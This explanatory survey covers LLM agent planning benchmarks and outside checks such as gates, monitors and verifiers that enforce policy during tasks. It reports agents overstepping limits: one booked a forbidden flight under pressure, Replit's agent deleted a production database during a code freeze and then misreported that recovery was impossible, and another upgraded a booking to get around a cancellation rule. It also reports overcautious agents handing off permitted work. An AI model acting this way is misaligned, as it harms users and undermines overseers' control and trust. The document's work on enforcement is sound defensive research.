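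GPT-5.6 did much better at declining impossible requests. It refused and gave the right reason in 97.0% of cases. The reason was a place that didn't exist, a missing flight connection or a budget too small for the cheapest trip. The agent could find each of these problems by searching the database.

GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a different kind of planning. *MindTopo* (September 2026), a benchmark of puzzles about knots, enclosures and similar spatial relations, reports average planning scores of 49.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 19.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the easiest level, GPT-6 Astra scored 81.9% and people scored 99.9%. These puzzles have little in common with keeping to a travel budget, so the results mainly show how quickly scores are still rising.

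### Whole plans, spare tools and missing information

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepPlanning*, reported in January that leading models still struggled with trips and shopping lists under overall limits on time and money. A June 2026 study compares planning a whole task in advance with choosing only the next few actions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tested 12 models that can read text and images. A language model judged the plans, so these rates are less certain than VAL's verdicts:

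| Model | Whole plan correct | Whole plan broke a constraint | Next steps correct | Next steps broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 16.4% | 77.4% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 16.7% | 80.1% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 24.4% | 77.3% | 3.9% |

The two settings used different tasks, but the difference in difficulty also appeared on 300 matched cases. Choosing the next steps is easier partly because the model can see the results of earlier actions and partly because one to three actions offer fewer chances to go wrong. The lower violation rate can mislead a developer because it covers only a few actions at a time. If an agent breaks a constraint in 5.9% of decisions, and the violations are independent, it will break at least one constraint in about 46% of tasks that take ten decisions.

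Irrelevant tools also made whole plans worse. Sun and colleagues added two to ten tools that resembled the useful ones but didn't help with the task. GPT-5's share of correct whole plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 79.3% to 67.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 77.2% to 69.9%. When the models chose only their next steps, the largest drop among the three was 6.7 points. A developer can avoid some of this loss by giving the agent only the tools it needs.

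Another part of the benchmark contained 400 impossible tasks, divided equally among four causes. GPT-5 refused 80% of those with contradictory constraints and 75% of those that lacked a necessary tool, but only 40% of those with missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72%, 16% and 19% respectively. In the trip example, an agent like these would probably notice a request for a room where dogs are both banned and allowed. It might not notice that the house rules are missing from the data, and could assume that the dog is allowed.

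Judging whether a goal is reachable may be a different skill from checking individual steps. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed how models with up to 27 billion parameters answered eight kinds of planning question. With larger models and longer reasoning, answers were more accurate about whether an action's preconditions held and what the action would change, but hardly more accurate about which situations could ever be reached. Strength in one skill didn't make up for weakness in the other. All the models were small, so the largest current ones may not share the pattern.

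Sun and colleagues also asked six openly available models to review and revise their own answers. With a list of six kinds of error to look for, every model improved its whole plans, by 13 to 29 points. However, the judge scored the plans with the same list, so the models knew which errors it would check for. Without the list, the changes ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7. When the models used the list to review next steps, five of the six did worse, apparently because they sometimes replaced a sound decision with a worse one, and the other did not change.

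### When the rule stands in the way of the goal

In most of these tests, an agent can follow the rules and still complete the task. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) studies tasks in which the rules and the goal conflict. In one, a traveller urgently needs to reach Tokyo by 9 a.m., but a hard rule forbids flying. The agent searches for trains and finds that the fastest arrives five hours late. It then writes that it must put the traveller's arrival first, and books a flight as an exception. When the request has no signs of urgency, the agent explains that no permitted route exists.

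Jiang and Tang measured the share of constraint checks that agents passed, and separately whether they reached the goal. A goal counted as reached even if the agent had broken a rule on the way, and a justified refusal counted as success on an impossible task. The scores combine travel planning with web tasks, other uses of software tools and a medical scenario:

| Model and method | Checks passed, low pressure | Checks passed, high pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | Goals reached, high pressure |
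|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ReAct | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o, rules repeated prominently | 68.3% | 51.1% | 61.0% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o, self-critique | 70.9% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReAct | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, ReAct | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, rules repeated prominently | 52.3% | 40.9% | 13.0% | 13.6% |

Under pressure, GPT-4o broke more rules and reached more goals, so it may have been breaking rules to reach goals. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke more rules and reached fewer goals, so some of its violations may have been simple failures. Repeating the rules prominently helped Qwen3-32B but not GPT-4o. Asking GPT-4o to review its plan for violations didn't help either.

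Jiang and Tang conclude that stronger reasoning makes the problem worse, because capable models write more elaborate justifications for breaking a rule. Their figures support this only weakly. Scores fell most for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these models started highest and still passed more checks under pressure than any of the smaller models. None of the models tested is newer than 2025. GPT-5.6 scored 97.0% on the impossible *TREK* tasks, so newer models may be better at refusing, although Qi and colleagues didn't design those tasks to make breaking a rule tempting.

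Compliance can also fall without a direct conflict. In a preliminary test on *TravelPlanner*, Jiang and Tang either lengthened the tasks to more than 50 steps or made the tools occasionally return errors and incomplete results. Both changes lowered the share of constraints that the agents met, and compliance fell more for the traveller's explicit constraints than for the commonsense ones.

They also had a verifier audit each plan before the agent carried it out, and report an improvement of only 3.2% in early tests. A verifier that reliably blocked bad plans would have stopped every violation of the rules it checked, so this one must have missed many violations or let the agent go ahead anyway.

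## How do prompts and outside checks compare while an agent is acting?

If a finished plan is rejected, the agent can try again, because nobody has booked anything yet. An agent that acts as it goes may have bought a non-refundable flight before anyone reviews the whole trip. A check on such an agent has to run before each action, and it can use only what has happened so far.

Many tools carry out any well-formed request, including one that the written policy forbids. If an airline's cancellation tool checks only that a booking exists, a forbidden cancellation produces no error, and the agent may report that everything went well. In July 2026, Reddy, Challaram and Basu found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that in 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures on a set of airline tasks, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error.

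### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with Replit's coding agent. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody should change the software. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin's screenshots showed the agent admitting that it had disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

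The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible. That was also wrong. LatestLY reproduces a later post in which Lemkin said the rollback had worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible". Tom's Hardware reported that, in response, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production databases. This is an outside control, because an agent with access only to the development copy can't delete live data, however it interprets its instructions.

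A single case proves that an agent can break a written prohibition in real use, but it can't show how often that happens, because nobody counted the freezes that agents respected. It also provides little evidence about the cause, because the agent wrote that it had "panicked" only afterwards, when Lemkin asked for an explanation. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, which dates the incident to 18 July 2025, still describes the deletion as something that "reportedly" happened. Estimating how much an outside check helps requires running many tasks both with and without it.

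### A gate for airline cancellations

τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, includes 50 airline tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings through tools. Its policy restricts cancellations. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, set out the conditions. The customer must not have flown any part of the booking, and one of four other things must be true: the booking is less than a day old, the airline cancelled a flight, the cabin is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the stated reason. A gate for this rule could look like this:

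```
def cancellation_gate(call, records, now):
    booking = records[call.booking_id]
    if booking.any_flight_flown:
        return reject("the customer has flown part of this booking")
    if (now - booking.created <= 24 hours
            or booking.cancelled_by_airline
            or booking.cabin == "business"
            or (booking.insured and
                call.reason in ["health", "weather"])):
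        return allow
    return reject("this booking is not eligible for cancellation")
```

Suppose a customer wants to cancel an economy booking and says it was made this morning. The agent proposes the cancellation, and the gate reads the record:

| Condition | Booking record | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No flight flown | None flown | Yes |
| Booked within 24 hours | Booked 26 hours ago | No |
| Airline cancelled a flight | No | No |
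| Business class | Economy | No |
| Insured, with a valid reason | No insurance | No |

The gate rejects the call, so the cancellation tool never runs. The agent receives the reason for the rejection instead of the tool's result, and it can explain the rule to the customer or propose something else. The customer's claim about the time makes no difference, because the gate takes the time from the record. A false claim about illness could still succeed if the customer had insurance, because the reason for cancelling comes from the conversation and can't be checked against the record.

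Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates as small Python functions that read the proposed call and the database without changing either. The gates don't use a model, so they add almost nothing to the running cost. If a gate crashes, the software lets the call go ahead. This keeps a bug from blocking legitimate requests, but it leaves the rule unenforced for that call. Blocking the call would be the safer default for a rule that allows no exceptions.

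### Four gates on 50 airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues ran the airline tasks with and without gates. The agent had the full policy in its prompt either way, so the experiment measures what gates add to a prompt. One gate covered cancellations, and the others blocked baggage updates that broke the allowance rules, any change to the number of passengers, and changes to a record the agent hadn't read.

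| Agent | Runs per task | Prompt only | Prompt and gates | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated | 15 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The repeat used different random seeds and closely matched the first result, so lucky runs are an unlikely explanation. But it used the same tasks and gates, so it can't show that the gates would help on new tasks. The GPT-5.2 result hasn't been replicated, and its interval almost reaches zero.

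Gates also made the weaker agent more consistent. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in all five runs on 8.0% of tasks with the prompt alone and on 26.0% with gates.

A gate can only change the outcome of a task if it blocks something. The overall gain is therefore an average of the gain on tasks where a gate fired and the gain on the rest, weighted by how common each kind of task is. For GPT-4o-mini, gates fired on 26 of the 50 tasks:

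$$\underbrace{\tfrac{26}{50} \times 19.2}_{\text{a gate fired}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{24}{50} \times 5.0}_{\text{no gate fired}} \approx 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4 \text{ points}$$

Success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on tasks where a gate fired. The 5-point rise on other tasks is within the margin of error. The pattern is stronger for GPT-5.2, whose success rose from 33.3% to 66.7% on the 18 tasks where a gate fired and fell slightly on the other 32.

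Blocking an agent's actions helps it succeed partly because of the tasks used in the test. *PolicyGuard* classifies 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones in which the agent should refuse a request that breaks the policy. In those tasks, stopping the forbidden change can be enough to leave the database correct. A company whose customers mostly ask for permitted things would see a smaller gain. The choice of tasks matters a lot in Reddy and colleagues' results, where the same experiment gave a gain of 30 points on eight tasks selected for this kind of failure.

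### Which gates did the work

Reddy and colleagues also audited five candidate gates, including one for basic-economy bookings that they left out of the main set. A block counted as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided that call:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Change in success without this gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | −2 points |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | +3 points |
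| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | +4 points |

They conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the improvement. It made half of all the blocks, never blocked a call wrongly, and was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. But the drop was only 2 points, far less than the 12.4 points that the main set of four gates added. The last column is probably too noisy to confirm or refute their conclusion, since removing the passenger gate, which also never blocked a call wrongly, appeared to raise success by 4 points.

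The cancellation gate clearly helped on a task in which the customer lies to get a cancellation. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 handled the task correctly in all 16 runs with gates, and in at most one of 16 without them. The prompt already contained the rule, so restating it more forcefully would not have corrected the false information.

Correctly blocking an action doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the job. In another task, the gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o-mini, which never found a permitted alternative and failed all five times.

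Two control experiments tested where gates stop being useful. In τ²-bench's retail domain, the tools already refuse many forbidden changes, such as cancelling an order that has left the warehouse. Adding gates there reduced successful runs from 40 of 64 to 37 of 64, but the drop could be chance and was partly due to a bug in one gate. The second experiment used 200 items from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call tools correctly. The gate never fired, and scores were about the same with and without it (51.0% and 52.5%). A developer who can change the tool may therefore not need a separate gate.

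The study does not show how much of the gain a better prompt could have achieved, because Reddy and colleagues did not test a more forceful statement of the rules or an extra review by the model. Part of the gain could also come from the rejection message, which gives the agent the reason a call was wrong, like the back-prompt in a generate-and-test loop.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a separate experiment on the same airline tasks, in which a gate also raised success, by 15 points (interval 4 to 26). The share of conversations with a change that wasn't in the reference solution fell by 19 points. The gate refused 33 calls, of which 14 were ineligible cancellations, again the most common kind.

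### Written rules for a coding agent

Developers often give coding agents a file of written rules, usually called AGENTS.md. The file might tell the agent to install packages with pnpm and never with npm. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) used language models to turn these rules into executable checks.

Different rules need checks at different moments. For a forbidden command, ContextCov places a small program with the same name in front of the real one. When the agent types `npm`, the substitute runs first and either passes the command on or blocks it and explains why. A program can check coding style only after the agent has written the code, so the agent then gets a list of violations and a chance to fix them. Other checks examine which parts of the software depend on which. If a rule calls for judgement, a language model gives a warning but doesn't block anything.

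The test used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, in which an agent has to fix real bugs in 12 Python projects. GPT-5.2 wrote the code under three conditions. In the first, it had only the written rules. In the second, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed each proposed fix against the rules and sent comments back, which Sharma calls reflection. In the third, the feedback came from the executable checks. Both kinds of feedback could run for up to five rounds.

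| | Written rules only | Review by a model | Executable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes with no violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Bugs fixed, by the benchmark's tests | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Bug fixed with no violations | 36.7% | 28.3% | 52.0% |

The first row favours the executable checks, because the agent in the third condition got feedback from the same checks that scored its result, and had up to five chances to satisfy them. The checks were also sometimes wrong. People examined a sample of 384 violations that the checks had found in the projects' existing code and judged about 83% to be real, so some of the violations counted against the other two conditions were probably false alarms.

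Executable checks compared much less favourably when Sharma had a different judge, the reviewing model, assess every final fix. It found no problems in 30.1% of the fixes made with executable checks and 29.2% of those made with written rules alone. Sharma suggests that the problems it did find were matters of style that the checks don't cover. That may be so, but the compliance gain still has no independent support.

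For the reviewed fixes, the paper reports 151 clean fixes out of 300 and 1.01 violations per fix under both the executable checks and the reviewing model. Such an exact match is unlikely. A separate breakdown also gives 151 for the executable checks, so the error is more likely to be in the reviewing model's figures. The 50.3% clean rate for the executable checks may well be right.

*NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates for customer-service agents, uses a stricter design. Its gates enforce one set of rules, and it counts violations using a second set, written separately by hand.

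The second row of the table is more trustworthy because SWE-bench's own tests decide whether a bug is fixed. With executable checks, the agent fixed 22 bugs that it missed with written rules alone, and missed 9 that it fixed with written rules alone. A paired test gives a p-value of 0.03, uncorrected for Sharma's three comparisons. This is modest evidence of better bug fixing, and there is no sign that enforcing the rules made it worse. The agent with written rules alone had no feedback rounds, so some of the improvement could come from the extra attempts.

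The violations that remained with ContextCov were all in the code itself. Once a check was in place, it stopped the forbidden command from running, but a style violation disappeared only if the agent corrected it. After the last round, 35 of the 300 fixes still broke a rule.

### Checking an action against the history

The current record isn't always enough to decide whether an action is allowed. In one airline run that He and colleagues describe, a customer asked GPT-5.4-mini to cancel two bookings, and the agent upgraded one to business class before cancelling it. The cancellation gate shown earlier would have allowed the cancellation because the record listed the booking as business class by then. He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but the benchmark gave the agent full credit. A company that wanted to forbid this would need a rule that takes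 earlier actions into account.

The trip with the dog has a simpler rule of this kind, which is that the agent may not pay for anything before the traveller confirms it. If the agent's actions are $a_1, a_2, \dots$, then for every payment $a_i$

$$a_i = \text{pay}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; a_j = \text{confirm}(x) \text{ for some } j < i$$

The item $x$ has to be the same in both places. Before each payment, a program searches the list of past actions for a matching confirmation:

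| Proposed action | Relevant history | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the outbound flight | No confirmations | Block |
| Record that the traveller confirms the flight | No rule applies | Allow |
| Pay for the outbound flight | Flight confirmed | Allow |
| Pay for the room | Only the flight confirmed | Block |

A rule that required only "a confirmation" would have allowed the last payment. The rule should probably also compare the approved price with the price charged. Otherwise the agent could get the traveller's approval for a $420 room and then pay $460 after a price change.

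The check's reliability also depends on who writes the history. Kamath and colleagues gave their agents an extra tool whose only function is to record the customer's approval. An agent that can call such a tool freely could record an approval the customer never gave. The guarantee is stronger if the customer records the approval by pressing a button.

### Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, lets developers attach conditions to rules about the sequence of actions. The shop's rule about identifying the customer first requires that the history contain a search by email that found someone, and that the order exist and belong to that person.

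When the model proposes a tool call, a solver tests whether the history with that call added could still satisfy every rule. If not, the model has to produce a different call. With openly available models, Agent-C can go back to the part of the call that caused the problem, such as a single argument, and regenerate from there. Outside software doesn't have enough control over commercial models to do this, so Agent-C asks them for a new call. Both methods enforce the rules, but Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of retail tasks when it could go back part of the way and 36.5% when it had to start each rejected call again.

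The table shows results on the original τ-bench for ordinary customer requests, as averages over three runs. A task counts as completed only if the agent also kept to the policy:

| Model and method | Retail: kept to policy | Retail: completed | Airline: kept to policy | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompt only | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
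| GPT-5, prompt only | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, model as judge | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

(Kamath and colleagues' overall prompt-only rates are lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they also include customers who try to get round the rules.)

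When only the prompt enforced the policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke it in 30% of the airline tasks. Agent-C prevented all of those violations but barely changed the share of tasks completed. The agent evidently either didn't know what to do instead or would have failed those tasks anyway. Task completion rose much more for the weaker Qwen3-32B, probably because it had broken so many rules that preventing the violations allowed it to complete many more tasks.

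The model judge in this comparison was DynaGuard, a small language model that other researchers trained to decide whether an agent's output breaks a stated policy. DynaGuard doubled the share of tasks in which Qwen3-32B followed the retail policy, but the share of tasks completed fell from 25.5% to 9.6%. DynaGuard also still let the agent open orders before identifying the customer.

AgentSpec, by contrast, is a program that applies coded rules, but it too fell well short of 100%. Kamath and colleagues say its rule language can't express conditions on stored data. AgentSpec also failed to enforce the limits on cancellations. It still completed slightly more of the airline tasks than Agent-C did with the same model.

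### Soteria

Agent-C decides about one call at a time and has no plan to offer when it blocks something. He and colleagues designed Soteria, published in November 2026, to give the agent a route to follow. It combines a check on the plan with a check on each action:

1. The agent writes a plan with branches, such as "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancel it, otherwise decline".
2. A program tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. If the proof fails, the agent revises the plan, up to eight times.
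3. While the agent acts, it sees the steps that remain. A monitor compares each proposed call with the history and blocks any call that would break a rule.

Suppose the agent looks up a booking and immediately tries to cancel it. The monitor searches the history for a call that checked whether the customer had already flown, finds none, and blocks the cancellation with a message naming the missing step. The agent runs the check, which confirms that the customer hasn't flown, and tries again. The monitor then allows the cancellation.

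The next table shows τ²-bench's airline tasks. The first figure in each cell is the share of tasks with no violation, and the second is the share that the agent completed without one. For the model judge, He and colleagues used Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, which here asked the agent's own model whether each call complied with the policy:

| Model | Prompt only | Model as judge | AgentSpec | Soteria |
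|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64% / 34% | 76% / 40% | 84% / 50% | 100% / 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% / 28% | 62% / 32% | 76% / 36% | 100% / 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% / 30% | 60% / 24% | 62% / 26% | 100% / 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% / 52% | 82% / 54% | 86% / 56% | 100% / 88% |

The model judge made little difference except with GPT-5.4-mini. The Claude Opus 4.6 agent committed 11 violations with or without the judge. This fits the weak results for models that review their own plans with only a general instruction to look for errors.

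As in the ContextCov test, the researchers scored all the methods with the same rules that Soteria enforced, and they corrected some of those rules and added others while auditing the results. Some rules also require agents to follow a specific procedure. For example, an agent would break the cancellation rule if it never called the checking tool, even if it had read the flight dates and correctly concluded that the customer hadn't flown. The prompt-only agents may therefore have done less harm than their compliance rates suggest.

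He and colleagues also built the system up one part at a time. With GPT-5.4-mini, 74% of tasks had no violation when the agent wrote a plan first. Proving the plan correct raised this to 80%, and adding a library of ready-made partial plans did not change it. Adding the monitor, which checks the agent's actions, raised it to 100%. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash were 54%, 56%, 58% and 100%. With the library, the program could verify 65 of GPT-5.4-mini's 68 plans, so most of the remaining violations probably occurred because the agent departed from a sound plan, which checking the plan in advance cannot prevent.

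The plan mattered more for completing tasks. On the 114 retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 46.5% without a violation when it had only the prompt, and 90.4% with Soteria. Only 7 points of that gap come from tasks that the prompted agent completed while breaking a rule. The larger problem was excessive caution, as the agent often gathered everything it needed and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the change. A gate can't correct that, because there is no forbidden action to block.

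In a five-run test with GPT-5.4-mini that allowed fewer plan revisions, Soteria completed an average of 50.8% of airline tasks without a violation, and AgentSpec, a simpler monitor, completed 48.0%. That difference could be due to chance. But Soteria had no violations in any run, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 and the prompt alone averaged 30.6.

The other result comes from 43 tasks involving files and documents in the Toolathlon benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of them with the prompt alone and 18.6% with Soteria. More than half of the tasks completed with the prompt alone broke a rule. If those count as failures, the prompted agent's rate falls to 11.6% and Soteria does better. Many of the rules concern procedure, such as reading a file back after writing it, so a user who cared only about the finished file would have been better off without enforcement.

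Soteria also costs more on conversational tasks, because it makes a new plan after each customer message. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 with the prompt alone.

### Duties that come later, and runs that stop halfway

A rule such as "read the file back after writing it" requires a later action. No single action breaks the rule, so a gate has no action to block. Soteria proves that every successful path through the plan includes the later step, and checks again when the task ends. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks such rules only after the run ends, when a program can report a violation but not prevent it.

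Elkoussy and Perez also compared different responses to a violation. They gave seven openly available models written procedures with up to 50 tool calls, using artificial tools that did simple arithmetic. Most failures were in the order of the calls. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, passed at least 98% of the checks on branch choice, argument values and number of calls, but only 62% of the checks on the overall sequence.

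In one version of the test, the software blocked a call that broke a rule and explained why, but let the call through if the model submitted it again. Compliance rose for five models and fell slightly for two strong ones. In a stricter version, the software ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Three of the seven models then complied less than they did with no intervention, because they lost the chance to recover.

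Ending a run can also do harm in real use. Elkoussy and Perez point out that stopping partway through a series of linked actions may leave things in an inconsistent state. Suppose the agent has paid $210 for the outbound flight and $420 for the room, and the only return flight left costs $290. A gate on the budget correctly blocks the payment, since only $270 remains. No rule has been broken, but the traveller and the dog have no way home. Checking the whole trip before the first payment would reduce that risk, and the gate would remain in case the agent departed from the plan or a price changed.

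## What happens when the verifier is wrong or incomplete?

A gate or a final check enforces only the rules in its code, using only the facts in its data. If the rules or the facts are wrong, the program can approve the same kind of bad trip every time.

### Four ways to approve a bad trip

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody encoded the constraint | The flight lands at 11 p.m., the hotel's reception closes at 10, and no check compares the two | Add a check |
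| Someone translated the rule wrongly | The room costs $210 a night for two nights, but the code counts one night | Correct the code |
| The verifier can't see a fact | The database says the room accepts dogs, but the hotel banned them last week | Get current data |
| The verdict is wrong although the rule is right | A language model knows the $900 limit but adds $210, $420 and $290 and gets $890 | Use a more reliable checker |

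With the $290 return flight, the trip costs $920. The code that counts one night arrives at $710 and approves it.

A better checking program only prevents errors in checking a plan against the rules it was given. *LeanPlan* (2026) notes that Abdulaziz and Lammich proved a plan validator correct in 2018, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Such a proof can't show that the hotel's pet rule is up to date or that someone remembered to include the reception hours.

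A checker can also evaluate a slightly different plan from the one the model wrote. *LexiCon* (2025), a planning benchmark, requires models to write actions in a fixed format. If an action doesn't match the format, the checker replaces it with the legal action whose spelling is most similar. This avoids penalizing typos in a benchmark, but a booking system that did the same could replace a nonexistent flight number with a real one and approve a trip the model didn't propose.

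### How many accepted plans are valid?

Suppose a proposed plan is valid with probability $p$, and the verifier has a false acceptance rate $a$ and a false rejection rate $r$. A fraction $p(1-r)$ of all proposals are valid and accepted, and a fraction $(1-p)a$ are invalid and accepted. The share of accepted plans that are valid is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)a}$$

When Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a Blocksworld checker, they found $a = 0.1855$ and $r = 0.1548$. With those rates, 1,000 proposed plans would give:

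| Chance that a plan is valid | Valid plans accepted | Invalid plans accepted | Share of accepted plans that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 338 | 111 | 75% |
| 4% | 34 | 178 | 16% |

The verifier is equally accurate in both rows. Its errors do the most harm on hard problems because the model proposes many more invalid plans there, and the verifier accepts a fixed fraction of them.

False acceptances also matter more than false rejections here. In the first row, eliminating false rejections would raise the share only from 75% to 78%, while halving false acceptances would raise it to 86%. If $a$ is zero, every accepted plan is valid, however poor the model is.

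### Why more attempts don't help

A generate-and-test loop stops at the first accepted plan. If the attempts are independent, an acceptance in round 15 is no more likely to be correct than one in round 1. Writing $s$ for the chance that the verifier accepts a proposal, $p(1-r)+(1-p)a$, the chance of ending with a valid plan within $N$ attempts is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

More attempts bring the second factor closer to 1, but they leave the first unchanged. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same formula and calls the first factor the "precision ceiling". For the problem with a 4% chance of a valid plan, the outcomes are:

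| Attempts allowed | Valid plan | Invalid plan | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 17.8% | 78.8% |
| 5 | 11.1% | 58.5% | 30.4% |
| 15 | 15.5% | 81.7% | 2.8% |

Unless feedback raises $p$, extra attempts mostly replace missing plans with invalid ones.

When problems vary in difficulty, plans accepted in later rounds are less likely to be valid than those accepted early. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of producing a valid plan on half the problems and a 4% chance on the other half. Of the plans accepted in the first round, 56% are valid. By the fifth round, the loop has finished most of the easier problems, and only 36% of newly accepted plans are valid.

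### Tests of repeated sampling

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used programming problems to show how an incomplete verifier accepts wrong answers. Models that are now outdated wrote programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and a much larger set of tests then determined whether that program was correct. Among the programs that passed the ordinary tests, the share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts.

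To explain the pattern, they divided the problems into easy and hard. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct program 87% of the time on easy problems and 13% on hard ones, and the tests accepted about a quarter of its wrong programs. Assuming the tests never reject a correct program, the formula gives the share of accepted programs that are correct as 96% on easy problems but only 37% on hard ones.

Stroebl and colleagues also accounted for the harm done by wrong programs. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even if computation was free. At that ratio, an accepted program does more good than harm on average only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. Errors increased steeply for some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, and gradually for others, and Stroebl and colleagues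 couldn't explain the difference.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same trend in mathematics by having people recheck answers that an automatic verifier had approved. The reviewers judged 28% of the answers wrong on problems that had needed two attempts, 35% on those that had needed three or four, and 49% on those that had needed five to eight. When two language models rechecked the answers, they judged only 24% and 13% of that last group wrong, so a model-based audit would have missed much of the problem.

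Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but a verifier can miss a larger share of them. Iyengar compared 17 models on programming problems and found that 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed the ordinary tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Stroebl and colleagues had found that programs that passed were more often correct when they came from stronger models. These findings can both be true because a stronger model writes correct programs more often (a higher $p$), even though more of its wrong programs pass (a higher $a$).

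Adding more language-model judges doesn't reliably correct a verifier's errors. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, however, voting raised the share of questions answered correctly by up to 4.8 percentage points.

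### Rules that depend on missing facts

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* focuses on facts that the agent can't see. In one case, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of its three files, called "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and human resources staff may see. Nothing in the information the agent receives marks the file as restricted.

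Putting the company's rules in the prompt helped some models much more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke the rules in 25% of risky cases, and GPT-5.4 nano broke them in 85%. A program that searched the visible text for signs such as sums of money and words about pay caught only 40% of violations.

A third approach, Sentinel, had access to the missing facts. It keeps records of people, documents and who may see what. For each proposed action, it updates a temporary copy of the records as if the action had happened, tests seven rules on the result, and then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user for clarification. The researchers applied it to completed runs, and human reviewers decided which of those runs had really broken a rule:

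| | Blocked | Not blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 267 | 37 |
| Runs without a violation | 5 | 290 |

Sentinel was right in 93.0% of runs, with a false acceptance rate of 12%. It asked for clarification in ten of the 37 missed cases. The test was favourable because the same researchers wrote the rules and the benchmark, and they gave Sentinel every relevant fact. Since no facts were missing, the errors came from the rules. In 24 of the missed cases, the rules didn't cover some detail of a risky case, and in the other 13, the agent did something unexpected in a case designed to be safe.

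In a separate test, the researchers deleted people and documents from the records at random. Sentinel blocked every violation when the records were complete, 87% with a tenth of the entries missing, and 52% with half missing. Deleting only the labels for how widely each item may be shared cut the blocking rate to 40%. The researchers counted only outright blocks, so the results don't show how often Sentinel would have asked the user instead.

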